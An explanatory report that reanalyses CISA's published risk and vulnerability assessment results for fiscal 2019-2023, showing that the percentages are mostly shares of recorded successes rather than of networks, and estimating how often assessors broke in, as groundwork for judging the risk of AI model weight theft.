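# What CISA's risk and vulnerability assessments show about how often networks are breached, and what that implies for the theft of AI model weights

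## What is a CISA risk and vulnerability assessment?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that helps civilian government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power, water, hospitals and ports, defend their computer networks. One of its services is the risk and vulnerability assessment, or RVA. With an organisation's permission, a CISA team spends two weeks attacking its network, first from outside and then from inside, and afterwards explains which attacks worked and how to fix the weaknesses they exploited.

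For fiscal years 2019 to 2023, CISA also pooled the results and published which attack techniques had succeeded. Statistics on real break-ins cover only the ones somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many attempts failed. CISA at least knows how many networks it attacked, so the RVAs are an appealing source for estimating how hard it is to steal something valuable from a network. This report is about stealing the weights of a frontier AI model. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

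### From request to report

An RVA begins when an organisation asks for one. CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment* (2022), a fact sheet for prospective hosts, divides the process after that request into four phases. In pre-planning, the organisation receives a briefing and signs the paperwork. In planning, the organisation and CISA agree on the dates, the contact people and the scope, meaning which kinds of test the team will run and how far they will reach. The results therefore cover only the systems that the host agreed to have tested.

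The third phase is one week of external testing and one week of internal testing. In the external week, the team probes whatever an outsider can reach, such as websites and remote-login services. The assessment can also include tests of wireless networks and "war dialling", which means calling an organisation's telephone numbers to find forgotten modems.

The team also tests the host's staff and technical defences by sending phishing emails, which carry a malicious link or attachment. To work, such an email must first get past the defences at the network's border, as CISA (2024) explains in its analysis of fiscal 2023. It must then either run malware on the recipient's machine or trick the recipient into typing a username and password into a fake site. Security software on the machine may still stop the attack.

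In the internal week the team works from inside the network, as if an intruder already had a foothold. CISA does not explain in the fact sheet how the team gets there. But the internal week is scheduled before the external week has produced any result, and the team gathers some of its data on site, so in practice the host has to let it in. The external week tests whether an outsider can get in, while the internal week tests how far someone already inside could go, so an organisation can do well on one and badly on the other.

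One case gives some idea of the difference. In January 2023 a large healthcare organisation that ran its software on its own premises asked for an RVA, which CISA later described in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2023). The team tested web applications, databases and wireless networks, sent phishing emails and tried to penetrate the network. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health-data privacy, recounted several ways in which the internal test succeeded. In one, a scan found a server without the patch for EternalBlue, a flaw in Windows file sharing, and the team used a well-known exploit to take control of the machine. The team also found the same passwords in use on more than one system. HIPAA Journal concluded that if an attacker had gained initial access, the internal weaknesses could have led to control of the whole domain (a term explained below).

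In part of an RVA, the team compares the settings of operating systems and databases with industry standards, without attacking them. CISA (2021), the analysis of fiscal 2020, also lists an evaluation of how well the host detects and responds to an attack among the methods an RVA "may" include, so two organisations that each had an RVA did not necessarily go through the same tests.

The teams also hold back in ways that real attackers do not. They look for the easiest and most opportunistic way in, avoid anything that would disrupt the host's operations, and steer away from malware. With only two weeks as well, an RVA probably understates what a patient intruder could do. Against that, the host has scheduled the test and opened the door for half of it. (CISA runs a longer, covert operation under the name of red team assessment, which is a different service.)

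In the last phase, the team briefs the host on its initial findings, delivers a final report within 10 days of finishing, and later follows up on the fixes. The report contains specific findings, recommended fixes and the technical details of each attack path. The service is free. CISA does not state the team's size in the fact sheet.

### Who gets one

CISA runs RVAs for federal civilian agencies, which exclude the military; selected state, local, tribal and territorial bodies; and public or private operators of critical infrastructure that it considers high priority. The US Coast Guard runs its own RVAs on maritime infrastructure, and the analyses for fiscal 2022 and 2023 combine its results with CISA's.

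Gabriel Davis, a risk operations lead at CISA, said in 2023 that RVAs were among the services organisations requested most and that the agency lacked the staff to meet every request (The Record, *CISA: Most cyberattacks on gov'ts, critical infrastructure involve valid credentials*). CISA chose among applicants based on its director's priorities, the threat landscape and the hostile activity it was seeing at the time. It brought in the Coast Guard partly so that more organisations could be tested.

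In the fact sheet, CISA describes the selection a little differently, writing that it manages the queue so that no sector takes a disproportionate share and the data represent the nation's diversity. The two accounts are compatible, but neither describes a random sample, since the organisations tested are those that wanted a test and that CISA thought worth testing. CISA also acknowledges in the 2023 analysis that the number of tests varies by sector.

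### ATT&CK: the vocabulary of the results

CISA classifies its teams' results using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real attackers do. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, compiles it from observed intrusions. The catalogue's two main levels are *tactics*, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, and *techniques*, which are ways of reaching those goals. For example, initial access, the first foothold in a network, is a tactic, and phishing is a technique for getting it. Another technique is the use of valid accounts, which means logging in with real credentials that were stolen, guessed, left at their default or never revoked.

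The version CISA used has 14 tactics, and the RVA results for fiscal 2023 fall under 11 of them. In order, these 11 follow the course of a break-in. The attacker gets a foothold (initial access), runs code (execution) and secures lasting access (persistence). The attacker then gains administrative rights (privilege escalation), avoids detection (defence evasion) and steals passwords (credential access). Next, the attacker maps the network (discovery), spreads from machine to machine (lateral movement) and gathers valuable data (collection), while keeping a channel open to outside servers (command and control). Finally, the attacker sends the data out through that channel or another (exfiltration). The other three tactics are reconnaissance and resource development, which are preparation, and impact, which means doing damage.

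One technique can serve several tactics. In its analysis of fiscal 2021, CISA (2022) reported the technique "valid accounts" under initial access, persistence, privilege escalation and defence evasion, with a different percentage for each. To interpret a figure for "valid accounts", a reader therefore needs to know which tactic it belongs to and what CISA took a percentage of.

Each written analysis combines successful techniques into a "sample attack path" and compares it with the methods of known state-linked hackers: Iran-linked APT39 for fiscal 2020, Russia's APT28 for 2021, and several Chinese groups, including Volt Typhoon, for 2023. The path is a composite, and CISA cautioned in the 2020 edition that it does not directly match what the teams did, so it does not describe a typical assessment.

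### Active Directory, password hashes and domain control

Much of an internal test involves Active Directory, Microsoft's system for deciding who may log in to what across an organisation. It keeps a central list of users, computers and groups, and runs on servers called domain controllers. The users and machines that one directory governs make up a *domain*.

When an employee types a password into an office laptop, the laptop checks it with a domain controller. If the password is right, the domain controller issues a kind of electronic voucher, which file servers, printers and internal applications accept without checking the password again. The employee's group memberships determine what they can open. Staff need only one password, and an administrator can cut off a departing employee's access by disabling one account. But if nobody remembers to disable the account, it keeps working, and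 CISA lists former employees' accounts among the ways its teams get in.

The directory stores a *hash* of each password rather than the password itself. A hash function H turns a password p into a string H(p) of fixed length. Computing H(p) is quick, but there is no practical way to recover p from H(p). At login, the system hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

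Someone who steals the hashes can still guess. The thief picks a candidate password, hashes it, looks for a match and tries the next one. People call this *cracking*. It takes place on the thief's own hardware, so a rule that locks an account after five wrong passwords does nothing to stop it. What decides the outcome is the number of candidates. Take 10¹¹ guesses a second, a pace that one high-end graphics card can manage against the fast hash Windows uses:

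- Eight random lower-case letters allow 26⁸ combinations, about 2 × 10¹¹. The card tries them all in roughly two seconds.
- Fourteen random letters and digits, in both cases, allow 62¹⁴ combinations, about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The same card would need some four million years.

Most people's passwords are not random, and attackers try lists of common ones first, so they tend to crack real passwords sooner than such calculations suggest.

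An attacker doesn't always need to crack a password hash. One of the login methods in Windows networks accepts the hash itself as proof of identity, so someone who has the hash can log in without knowing the password. This technique is called *pass the hash*, and CISA's teams used it in fiscal 2020 to move from machine to machine.

The most valuable account for an intruder is a domain administrator's. By default, domain administrators have full rights on every computer that has joined the domain. They can reset anyone's password, create accounts, add themselves to any group and push software or settings to thousands of machines at once. They can also copy all the password hashes in the directory, which lets them log in as anybody. An intruder with these powers has *domain control* and little need to break into anything else, because the network accepts the intruder's commands as legitimate.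 CISA wrote in the 2020 analysis that such access could let an attacker impair functions critical to the organisation's mission, possibly to the point of losing equipment. Stolen hashes can lead directly to domain control. In fiscal 2023, Coast Guard teams got into domain administrator accounts by cracking hashes.

Control of the domain does not automatically give access to a system with its own separate logins, a cloud service not linked to the directory, a machine off the network, or a file whose encryption key is stored elsewhere. But the people who manage those systems often work on computers that belong to the domain. Whoever controls the domain can take over such a computer and wait for its user to log in.

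### The yearly publications

The series began with a chart for fiscal 2019, for which CISA mapped 44 of that year's RVAs to ATT&CK, according to Security Magazine's *CISA releases FY2019 Risk Vulnerability Assessment Infographic* (2020). A written analysis has accompanied each chart since fiscal 2020, according to CISA's publications page, *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*. The counts for fiscal 2020, 2021 and 2023 come from these analyses, and the count for fiscal 2022 comes from the release notice, CISA (2023). A US fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends.

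| Fiscal year | Assessments | Published | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44 | October 2020 (date of news report) | Chart |
| 2020 | 37 | July 2021 | Chart and analysis |
| 2021 | 112 | May 2022 (analysis) | Chart and analysis |
| 2022 | 121 | July 2023 | Chart and analysis |
| 2023 | 143 | September 2024 | Chart and analysis |

That makes 457 assessments, 264 of them from the last two years. The 2023 figure is slightly uncertain because CISA's chart, *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), lists 145 assessments, while the analysis lists 143. The difference hardly affects any percentage, but it suggests that nobody reconciled the two documents before publication.

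CISA appears not to have published an edition for fiscal 2024 or 2025. In October 2025, its *Cyber Assessments* web page still listed the 2023 analysis as the latest. Earlier editions came out between about eight months and a year after the fiscal year ended, so the 2024 edition was due by then. The newest published results therefore describe networks as they were more than three years ago. The fiscal 2024 tests would have finished in September 2024, before the agency's upheavals began, so the data for that year probably exist.

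### The programme since 2025

Early in 2025 CISA ended contracts that had helped to staff its red teams, which are a separate service from the RVA but draw on the same skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* reported an account by Christopher Chenoweth, a penetration tester who had worked for CISA under contract. He wrote that the administration's cost-cutting office had eliminated a red team and its support staff, more than 100 people in all, and then a second red team the following week. CISA disputed reports of layoffs, saying in a press statement that it had ended contracts to remove duplication, that no CISA employee had lost a job over it, and that its red teams were working without interruption. Both accounts could be true if the people who left were contractors and the people who stayed were employees. Either way, CISA had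 fewer people who could do this sort of work.

CISA also lost employees. It was among the agencies that dismissed staff during the government shutdown of October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland's Cybersecurity Agency* (2025). *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that by August 2026 almost 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, had been fired or had quit since the change of administration. Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate how the losses had affected CISA's work. The office was still deciding whether to do so.

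CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people, with priority for operational teams and regional staff, and about 250 candidates were awaiting clearance in September 2026, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut a net total of about 867 positions, according to *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that a Trump administration budget proposal would cut the team that performs vulnerability assessments for critical infrastructure, and expected fewer penetration tests as a result. Congress decides the agency's final budget.

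Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reported that at the start of September 2026 CISA dropped six of the free assessments it offers to infrastructure operators, citing workload. CISA offers many free assessments, so this alone does not mean that RVAs have stopped. It is hard to say how many RVAs the agency still carries out in a year.

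More changes may follow. CISA's strategy "CISA 2030", published on 26 October 2026, includes a review of whether the agency's existing capabilities serve its new goals (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). The review is scheduled to take a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*), so the future of the RVA may not be settled before late 2027.

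## What do the published percentages measure?

In its analysis of fiscal 2023, CISA wrote that valid accounts were "responsible for 41% of successful attempts" at initial access. The 41% is a share of break-ins. Someone who wants to know how easily an intruder could reach a valuable file needs the share of tested networks that fell to a stolen, guessed or default password. That share could be more than twice as high, because CISA's teams seem to have recorded more than two break-ins for every network they tested.

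A percentage printed beside an attack technique could be any of three things:

- The *share of assessments* is the number of organisations at which the technique worked at least once, divided by the number tested.
- The *share of recorded successes* is the number of successes with that technique, divided by all the successes under the same tactic. Within a tactic, these shares add up to 100%.
- The *success rate*, in the ordinary sense, is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

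Only the share of assessments in which a technique worked shows how many networks were open to it. CISA's charts do not include the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate per attempt from them.

An invented example shows how much the first two can differ. Suppose a team tests ten networks and gets in with valid accounts at nine, with phishing links at six and through an unpatched website at three. That makes 18 successes. Valid accounts work in 90% of the assessments but make up 50% of the successes. The next year, the team finds the same weaknesses at the same ten networks and also gets in through a forgotten modem at each. There are now 28 successes, and valid accounts make up only 32% of them, even though they still work at nine of the ten networks.

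### The change after fiscal 2019

The percentages in the fiscal 2019 chart are shares of that year's 44 assessments. For example, 45.5% is 20 of the 44, and 68.2% is 30. The percentages under one tactic need not add up to 100%, because several techniques can succeed against the same network.

A year later CISA used a different denominator. In its analysis of fiscal 2020, it attributed 11.8% of "successful attempts at gaining initial entry" to valid accounts and another 11.8% to flaws in internet-facing applications. These figures can't be shares of the 37 organisations CISA tested, because four organisations would be 10.8% and five would be 13.5%. But CISA's wording was already loose. In the same passage it wrote that phishing links gave its teams initial access "49 percent of the time", which sounds like a success rate.

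The figures for fiscal 2021 show that the percentages are not shares of assessments. CISA's *FY21 RVA Results*, the chart for that year, gives the complete list of eight initial access techniques, at 51.5%, 36.0%, 5.1%, 2.2%, 1.5%, 1.5%, 1.5% and 0.7%, which add up to exactly 100%. There were 112 assessments that year, so a technique that worked in even one of them would have a share of at least 0.9%, which is more than the 0.7% listed for the last technique. The top figure doesn't fit either, since 57 of 112 is 50.9% and 58 of 112 is 51.8%.

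Yet CISA explained the percentages on the chart itself with the example that valid accounts gave initial access in 51.5% "of the FY21 RVAs", which is arithmetically impossible. In its written analysis of the same year, CISA correctly described the number as 51 percent of successful attempts to gain initial access.

CISA continued to mislabel the percentages in fiscal 2023, when it captioned the chart as showing each technique's "success rate" across 145 assessments. Three initial access techniques are listed at 0.31%, but 0.31% of 145 assessments is less than half an assessment, so these figures cannot be shares of assessments. The same is true if the total is 143, the number given in the written analysis and the release notice, CISA (2024). CISA's overview page for the series still describes all the charts from fiscal 2019 onwards as giving a "success rate percentage", and does not mention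 that the 2019 chart uses different units from the later ones.

### Working back to the counts

CISA does not publish the number of successes behind its percentages, but readers can often work it out. Every percentage under a tactic must be a whole number of successes divided by the same total. Most totals cannot produce all the published percentages, so readers can look for the smallest total that does. The counts that follow are this reference's calculations, not CISA's.

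Take initial access in fiscal 2023, where the chart gives two decimals:

1. The smallest figure is 0.31%. If it stands for one success, the total lies between 318 and 327, since one divided by any other total rounds to something else.
2. Two techniques stand at 0.92%, three times as much. Three successes make 0.92% only if the total is 325, 326 or 327.
3. Valid accounts stand at 41.28%. No whole number makes 41.28% of 325 or of 326, but 135 of 327 does.

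The other percentages also match whole-number counts out of 327. Phishing links, at 26.30%, are 86 of 327, and the 12 counts (135, 86, 31, 21, 20, 16, 9, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1) add up to 327. The same search gives a total for each of the other years in which the percentages are shares of successes.

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Smallest total of initial-access successes that fits | Most common technique |
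|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37 | 51 | Phishing links, 25 (49%) |
| 2021 | 112 | 136 | Valid accounts, 70 (51.5%) |
| 2022 | 121 | about 210 | Valid accounts, about 113 (54%) |
| 2023 | 143 | 327 | Valid accounts, 135 (41.28%) |

Arithmetic alone can't show that the smallest total is the true one. The fraction 135/327 equals 270/654, so doubling or tripling every count leaves every percentage unchanged. Even more totals fit where CISA printed only one decimal. For fiscal 2021, a total of 1,000 successes would reproduce the list just as well as 136 (515 successes with valid accounts, 360 with phishing links, and so on), though it would mean the teams found about nine ways into every network.

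Larger totals would require unusual coincidences. For the fiscal 2023 total to be 654, all 12 counts would have to be even, and each of the three rarest techniques would have to have worked exactly twice. If counts were odd or even at random, all 12 would be even about once in 4,000 cases. But they would always be even if the database held two copies of each entry, so 327 is by far the most likely total but not certain.

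The fiscal 2021 chart allows a better check, because some techniques appear in it under several tactics. It lists valid accounts at 72.0% under persistence, 47.4% under privilege escalation and 25.0% under defence evasion. With the smallest totals for these tactics, which are 100, 152 and 288, each percentage equals 72 successes. Two other techniques appear under both privilege escalation and defence evasion, and their counts also match: process injection has 30 successes under each tactic, and access token manipulation has 25. Wrong totals would be unlikely to produce so many matches unless they were all wrong by the same factor.

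The agreement also suggests that CISA compiled that year's chart by recording each use of a technique once and then counting it under every tactic the technique can serve. If so, the 72.0% under persistence is largely the same set of findings divided by a smaller total, and isn't separate evidence that the teams relied on valid accounts to keep their access. The pattern was gone by fiscal 2023, when the percentages for valid accounts fit 135 successes under initial access, 111 under persistence, 101 under privilege escalation and 114 under defence evasion.

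### From successes to networks

A count of successes puts a ceiling on the share of assessments. If a technique succeeded *n* times across *A* assessments, it cannot have worked at more than *n* organisations, nor at more than *A*. The ceiling is therefore *n*/*A*, or 100% if *n* is larger than *A*. For valid accounts under initial access in fiscal 2023 it is 135/143, or 94%. (If the true total were 654, the count would be 270 and there would be no useful ceiling at all.)

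The count sets no comparable minimum, because it guarantees only that valid accounts worked at one organisation or more. One team may have logged in with a default password, a former employee's account and a guessed password at the same organisation, and recorded three successes. In principle, a minority of very weak networks could account for most of the 135 successes.

How close the real share is to the ceiling depends on what the teams counted as one success, which the chart doesn't define. The counts suggest that the teams recorded each technique at most once per assessment, although CISA's phrase "successful attempts" suggests that they recorded every attempt that worked. The method above gives a total for each of the 11 tactics in the fiscal 2023 chart, from 123 successes for exfiltration to 1,372 for discovery, and no technique's count exceeds the number of assessments, 143. An intruder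 inside a Windows network repeatedly looks up accounts, shared folders and password rules, so if every use counted, some discovery techniques should have counts well above 143, but the highest is 107.

One would expect that pattern if the teams marked each technique at most once per assessment under a given tactic. The ceiling would then be the actual share, and valid accounts would have worked at 94% of the tested organisations. This reading seems more likely, but it is an inference from a pattern, and CISA could easily confirm or refute it. Even then, 94% would not be the share of networks that an outsider could enter, because CISA includes accounts that its teams obtained from inside the network.

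The published percentage for a technique can move in the opposite direction from the share of assessments in which it succeeded. Among techniques for persistence, or keeping access to a network, the figure for valid accounts fell from 72% in fiscal 2021 to 42% in fiscal 2023. Over the same period, the count rose from 72 successes in 112 assessments to 111 in 143, so the maximum possible share of assessments in which the technique succeeded rose from 64% to 78%. By then, the teams were recording many more ways of keeping access, such as hidden files, and these made up a growing part of the total successes.

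Mistaking a share of successes for a share of assessments probably understates the danger of initial access, because the table above shows more initial-access successes than assessments in every year. The same mistake can overstate the danger of exfiltration. In fiscal 2023, the most common way of getting data out of the network made up 41% of the 123 exfiltration successes. That is 51 successes, so it worked at no more than 36% of the organisations. The 36% figure is the relevant one for the theft of a file.

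### A fall that may not have happened

The change of denominator distorts comparisons over time more than anything else, and name-resolution poisoning is the clearest example. In this technique, when a computer looks up a server, an attacker already inside the network sends a false reply that directs the computer to the attacker's machine. The figure for this technique was 68.2% in the fiscal 2019 chart and 19.9% in the fiscal 2021 chart, where it was still the most successful way of stealing credentials. Because the denominator changed, the drop alone doesn't show that organisations had mostly fixed a serious weakness within two years.

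But the 68.2% is a share of assessments (30 of 44), while the 19.9% is a share of credential access successes. The smallest number of successes that fits all of the fiscal 2021 figures for credential access is 306. At that total, poisoning accounts for 61 successes, which could have come from as many as 61 of the 112 organisations, or 54%.

CISA's own wording made the false comparison easier. In the 2021 analysis, CISA wrote that its team had succeeded with poisoning "in 20 percent of assessments", which would be about 22 organisations. The next sentence gives the figure for passwords found in files as a percentage "of instances", although both figures come from the same column of the chart. Later editions repeated the error. CISA reported that poisoning succeeded in 17% of assessments in fiscal 2022, a figure The Record repeated, and in 13% in fiscal 2023. The only credential-access figure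 in the fiscal 2023 chart that rounds to 13% is 12.55%, which fits 87 of 693 successes.

| Fiscal year | Published figure | What it is a share of | Count that fits | Highest possible share of assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 68.2% | Assessments | 30 of 44 | 68% (exact) |
| 2021 | 19.9% | Successes | 61 of 306 | 54% |
| 2023 | 13% (12.55% in the chart) | Successes | 87 of 693 | 61% |

The published figures fall by four-fifths, from 68% to 13%, but the ceilings in the last column barely fall. If the teams recorded poisoning at most once per assessment, the real shares were 68%, 54% and 61%, and even the drop from 68% to 54% would occur by chance roughly one time in ten in random samples of this size. If some assessments recorded it several times, the real decline was steeper. The published percentages fit either case, so they are not evidence that organisations have dealt with the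 problem.

### Errors in the charts

The reconstruction also reveals misprints in the fiscal 2021 chart. The first page lists the top three techniques under each tactic, the second page lists all of them, and the two pages disagree in three places. One page lists Windows Management Instrumentation, a built-in tool for running commands on other machines, at 11.0% and the other lists it at 1.0%. It ranks third in its list, above a technique at 9.3%, so the 1.0% must be missing a digit. The other two disagreements are 13.2% against 13.4% and 28.7% against 28.1%. The first page is right in both cases, because only its figures correspond to whole numbers of successes (38 of 288 and 39 of 136).

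In the fiscal 2023 chart, one technique under privilege escalation is listed at 5.34%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 226 successes. Swapping two digits gives 3.54%, or eight successes, and the counts then add up to 226. Under credential access, the chart gives a combined 9.51% for the minor techniques, but the individual figures listed beneath add up to only about 7.2%. Their labels are also wrong. Nearly all are methods of keeping access, in the same order as in the persistence list, so someone seems to have copied them from there. The chart therefore doesn't show which techniques those successes used.

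None of this changes the main figures much, but it does suggest that nobody at CISA checked the charts against the underlying counts before publication. That makes it more plausible that a wrong caption could survive for years. CISA does warn on its overview page that the sample is too small for a "rigorous statistical representation" of the country's organisations. But that warning is about how far the results generalise, and it would not help a reader who has the wrong denominator.

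### What the press made of it

Journalists mostly followed the captions when interpreting the figures. Dark Reading's *CISA Analysis Reveals Successful Attack Techniques of FY 2020* (2021) reported that phishing links gave initial access in 49% of RVAs, and that valid accounts gave higher privileges in 37.5% of them. The second figure cannot be a share of RVAs, because there were 37 RVAs and 37.5% of 37 is not a whole number. It is the share of successes at that stage that CISA attributed to valid accounts. SecurityWeek's *CISA Releases Analysis of 2020 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* took percentages from the same analysis, all of them shares of successes, and presented them within a few lines as shares of "attacks", "RVAs", "incidents" and "cases".

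Other reports described the tests as real attacks. The Record began its story on fiscal 2022 by stating that more than half of all cyberattacks on government bodies and critical infrastructure involved valid accounts. Cybersecurity Dive concluded that valid accounts and phishing together accounted for nearly 90% of "infiltrations last year". A year later it reported that attackers had used valid accounts in two out of five successful intrusions into critical infrastructure. The intruders in all these cases were the assessment teams, and how often they used a technique doesn't show how often criminals or foreign intelligence services use it.

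Duo, a company that sells login security, made a third kind of mistake. It reported that 33% of phishing attempts had succeeded in fiscal 2022, when phishing links made up about a third of the recorded successes. Other CISA figures quoted in the same article show that Duo's claim cannot be right. Defences at the network's border blocked 13% of the attempts, and defences on the recipients' machines blocked 78% of the links or attachments. If the 78% applies to what got past the border, about 19% (0.87 × 0.22) reached a user unhindered, so the success rate would have been well under 33% even if every one of those users had fallen for the email. CISA had also encouraged this reading by writing in its 2021 analysis that phishing links were "successful 36 percent of the time", where 36% was again a share of successes.

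Two of the figures in the fiscal 2023 analysis are shares of assessments, and both come from the Coast Guard. Its teams cracked password hashes to get into domain administrator accounts in 89% of their assessments, and 94.4% of the organisations they tested had default passwords. The smallest number of assessments that fits both figures is 18, which would make them 16 of 18 and 17 of 18. CISA gave the 89% in the sentence right after the 41% for valid accounts, which is a share of successful attempts, and did not point out that the denominator had changed. The Record's story on that edition quoted both sentences word for word, so it kept both denominators.

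## How often did assessors get in from outside?

In fiscal 2019, CISA's teams got in from outside at between 20 and 23 of the 44 organisations they assessed, or about half. It is the only year for which the published figures give both a lower and an upper limit. Phishing links worked at 20 organisations (45.5%), and the other initial access techniques on CISA's chart add up to three successes (6.8%). The total is 23 (52.3%) if those three came at organisations where phishing links had failed, and 20 if they came at organisations where links had also worked.

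The upper limit holds only if CISA listed every technique that worked. An organisation could also leave phishing out of the scope of its test and still count among the 44. If, hypothetically, ten had done so, phishing links would have worked at 20 of the remaining 34, or 59%. Because the sample is so small, 20 successes out of 44 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to 60%, even if the organisations had been chosen at random.

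The other half kept the teams out only for a week, so for a persistent intruder, half is probably a low estimate.

From fiscal 2020 onwards, CISA published shares of recorded successes, which can't be added up to find how many organisations the teams entered. For example, the 327 successes in fiscal 2023 could be spread across all 143 networks or concentrated in a hundred weak ones.

### Phishing links, valid accounts and exploited applications

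For the later years, the best substitute is the number of successes per assessment, using counts derived from the percentages. As before, this is only an upper limit on the share of assessments with a success. Each table cell gives the published percentage, then the successes per assessment. The 2019 percentages are shares of assessments, and the rest are shares of recorded successes.

| Fiscal year | Phishing links | Valid accounts | Exploited public-facing applications |
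|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 45.5%; 0.45 | at most 6.8%; 0.07 | at most 6.8%; 0.07 |
| 2020 | 49%; 0.68 | 11.8%; 0.16 | 11.8%; 0.16 |
| 2021 | 36.0%; 0.44 | 51.5%; 0.63 | at most 5.1%; 0.06 |
| 2022 | about a third; 0.59 | 54%; 0.93 | at most about 13%; 0.2 |
| 2023 | 26.30%; 0.60 | 41.28%; 0.94 | 4.89% to 9.48%; 0.11 to 0.22 |

Some entries in the last column are upper limits. In fiscal 2021, the third-largest share under initial access was 5.1%, so exploited applications accounted for at most that much. In fiscal 2022, all methods other than valid accounts and phishing links together accounted for about 13%, so the share for exploited applications was no higher than that.

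The text of CISA's chart file for fiscal 2023 lists four mid-range shares separately from their labels, so it doesn't show which share belongs to which label. The shares are 9.48%, 6.42%, 6.12% and 4.89%, which fit 31, 21, 20 and 16 successes. The labels are password cracking, exploited applications, phishing attachments and a general category for targeted phishing. The table therefore gives exploited applications the whole range, from 4.89% to 9.48%.

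Whatever the true figure within that range, assessors broke in through a flaw in a website or another internet-facing service much less often than through phishing. In its analysis of fiscal 2020, CISA noted that such flaws are typically public knowledge and that attack code for them is often already circulating. The low figures therefore suggest that most hosts had patched the known flaws in their internet-facing systems. They don't show how the same hosts would fare against an attacker with an exploit that nobody else knows about.

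Successful phishing links per assessment fell from 0.68 in fiscal 2020 to 0.44 in fiscal 2021, then rose to 0.59 in fiscal 2022 and 0.60 in fiscal 2023. Their published share of all successes nearly halved between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2023, mainly because the teams recorded many more successes of other kinds. The falling share is therefore weak evidence that email filters and staff training improved. If any year is unusual, it is fiscal 2020, which also had the fewest assessments, at 37.

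Links are also only one kind of phishing. In fiscal 2020 attachments added another 9.8% of successes, or five, bringing the total for links and attachments to 0.81 per assessment. In fiscal 2023 two of the four middling shares were for phishing, so links, attachments and the general phishing category together accounted for 122 to 138 successes, or 0.85 to 0.97 per assessment. These figures are not shares of organisations, because more than one kind of phishing can work at the same organisation, but there is no sign in them that phishing had become harder.

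### Why did valid accounts rise so fast?

Assessors succeeded with valid accounts 0.16 times per assessment in fiscal 2020, 0.63 times in fiscal 2021 and 0.94 times in fiscal 2023. Taken literally, this would mean that in three years, logging in with someone's real password went from an occasional way into a network to a nearly universal one.

The organisations themselves are unlikely to have changed so much. Default passwords and forgotten accounts are old problems, and nothing obvious would make them four times as common within a year. The mix of organisations did change, since CISA tested three times as many in fiscal 2021 as in fiscal 2020. The Coast Guard's results can't explain the biggest jump, because they joined the series only in fiscal 2022, after it had happened.

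A change in what the teams recorded explains more. For fiscal 2020, CISA described valid accounts as something an outsider would find: passwords written into the code of web applications, default logins for well-known products, and account details leaked on a public forum or in a code repository. A year later, its examples were former employees' accounts still in Active Directory and default administrator accounts. It added that in many cases the account let the team install or run insecure software on a system. Much of that sounds like work from inside the network.

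The fiscal 2021 counts fit this explanation closely, because CISA seems to have counted each use of a technique that year under every tactic it can serve. The 70 successes with valid accounts under initial access nearly match the 72 under each of three later tactics. If so, a team that logged in to an internal server with a default password during the second week would have added one to the count for initial access.

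Phishing may also have added to the count. If the team captures a username and password with a fake login page and then logs in with them, a careful tester could record that one break-in under both phishing links and valid accounts.

The remaining possibility is that the teams counted accounts the hosts had given them for the internal test. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Cyber Trends and Insights in the Marine Environment 2024* defines the starting point of the Coast Guard's internal tests as a foothold with the rights of an ordinary user. If the hosts of RVAs supplied such an account and the teams logged it as initial access, the count would be close to one per assessment every year. It was 0.93 per assessment in fiscal 2022 and 0.94 in fiscal 2023.

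The fiscal 2023 chart also suggests that some of the successes CISA lists under initial access came after the team was already inside. The category includes at least 16 successes for password cracking, and teams usually collect the hashes for cracking from inside the network. (An exception is a wireless network, whose password a team can crack after recording a login over the air.) It also includes one success for process injection (hiding code inside a running program), which only works on a machine the attacker has already reached.

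Still, CISA never describes valid accounts as accounts that the host provided, and default passwords could also explain the 94%. Coast Guard teams found default passwords at 94.4% of the organisations they assessed in 2023. If CISA's teams found them about as often and recorded each as a valid account, the ratio would be about the same even if hosts had provided no accounts.

It seems close to certain that the recording changed for fiscal 2021, but only plausible that handed-over accounts were counted. Either way, the 0.94 mixes break-ins from outside with logins from inside, so it is not a good estimate of how often an outsider could get in with a stolen or guessed password. CISA could settle this by publishing how many of the 135 accounts worked from the internet.

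### From an email to a foothold

CISA's figures for blocked phishing emails in fiscal 2022 were 13% at the network's border and 78% on the recipients' devices. As worked out earlier, about 19% of the emails got past both if the 78% applies to what the border let through. An attacker can send more than one. If each email has the same chance and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes both defences is

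1 − (1 − 0.19)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The 88% figure assumes that each email passes or fails independently, which is a strong assumption. A filter that recognises an attachment as malicious will usually recognise the next nine copies too. In the extreme case where all ten emails are blocked or all ten pass, the chance that any of them passes stays at 19%. An attacker can get closer to 88% by varying the wording, the link and the file.

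The 78% might also refer to all the emails sent, including those the border defences had stopped. Then only 9% would pass both stages, and the chance that at least one of ten independent emails got through would be 61%. The 13% is also uncertain, because organisations often exempt test emails from their filters so that an exercise measures the staff and not the software. If some of CISA's hosts did that, the border defences would stop real emails more often than they stopped the test emails.

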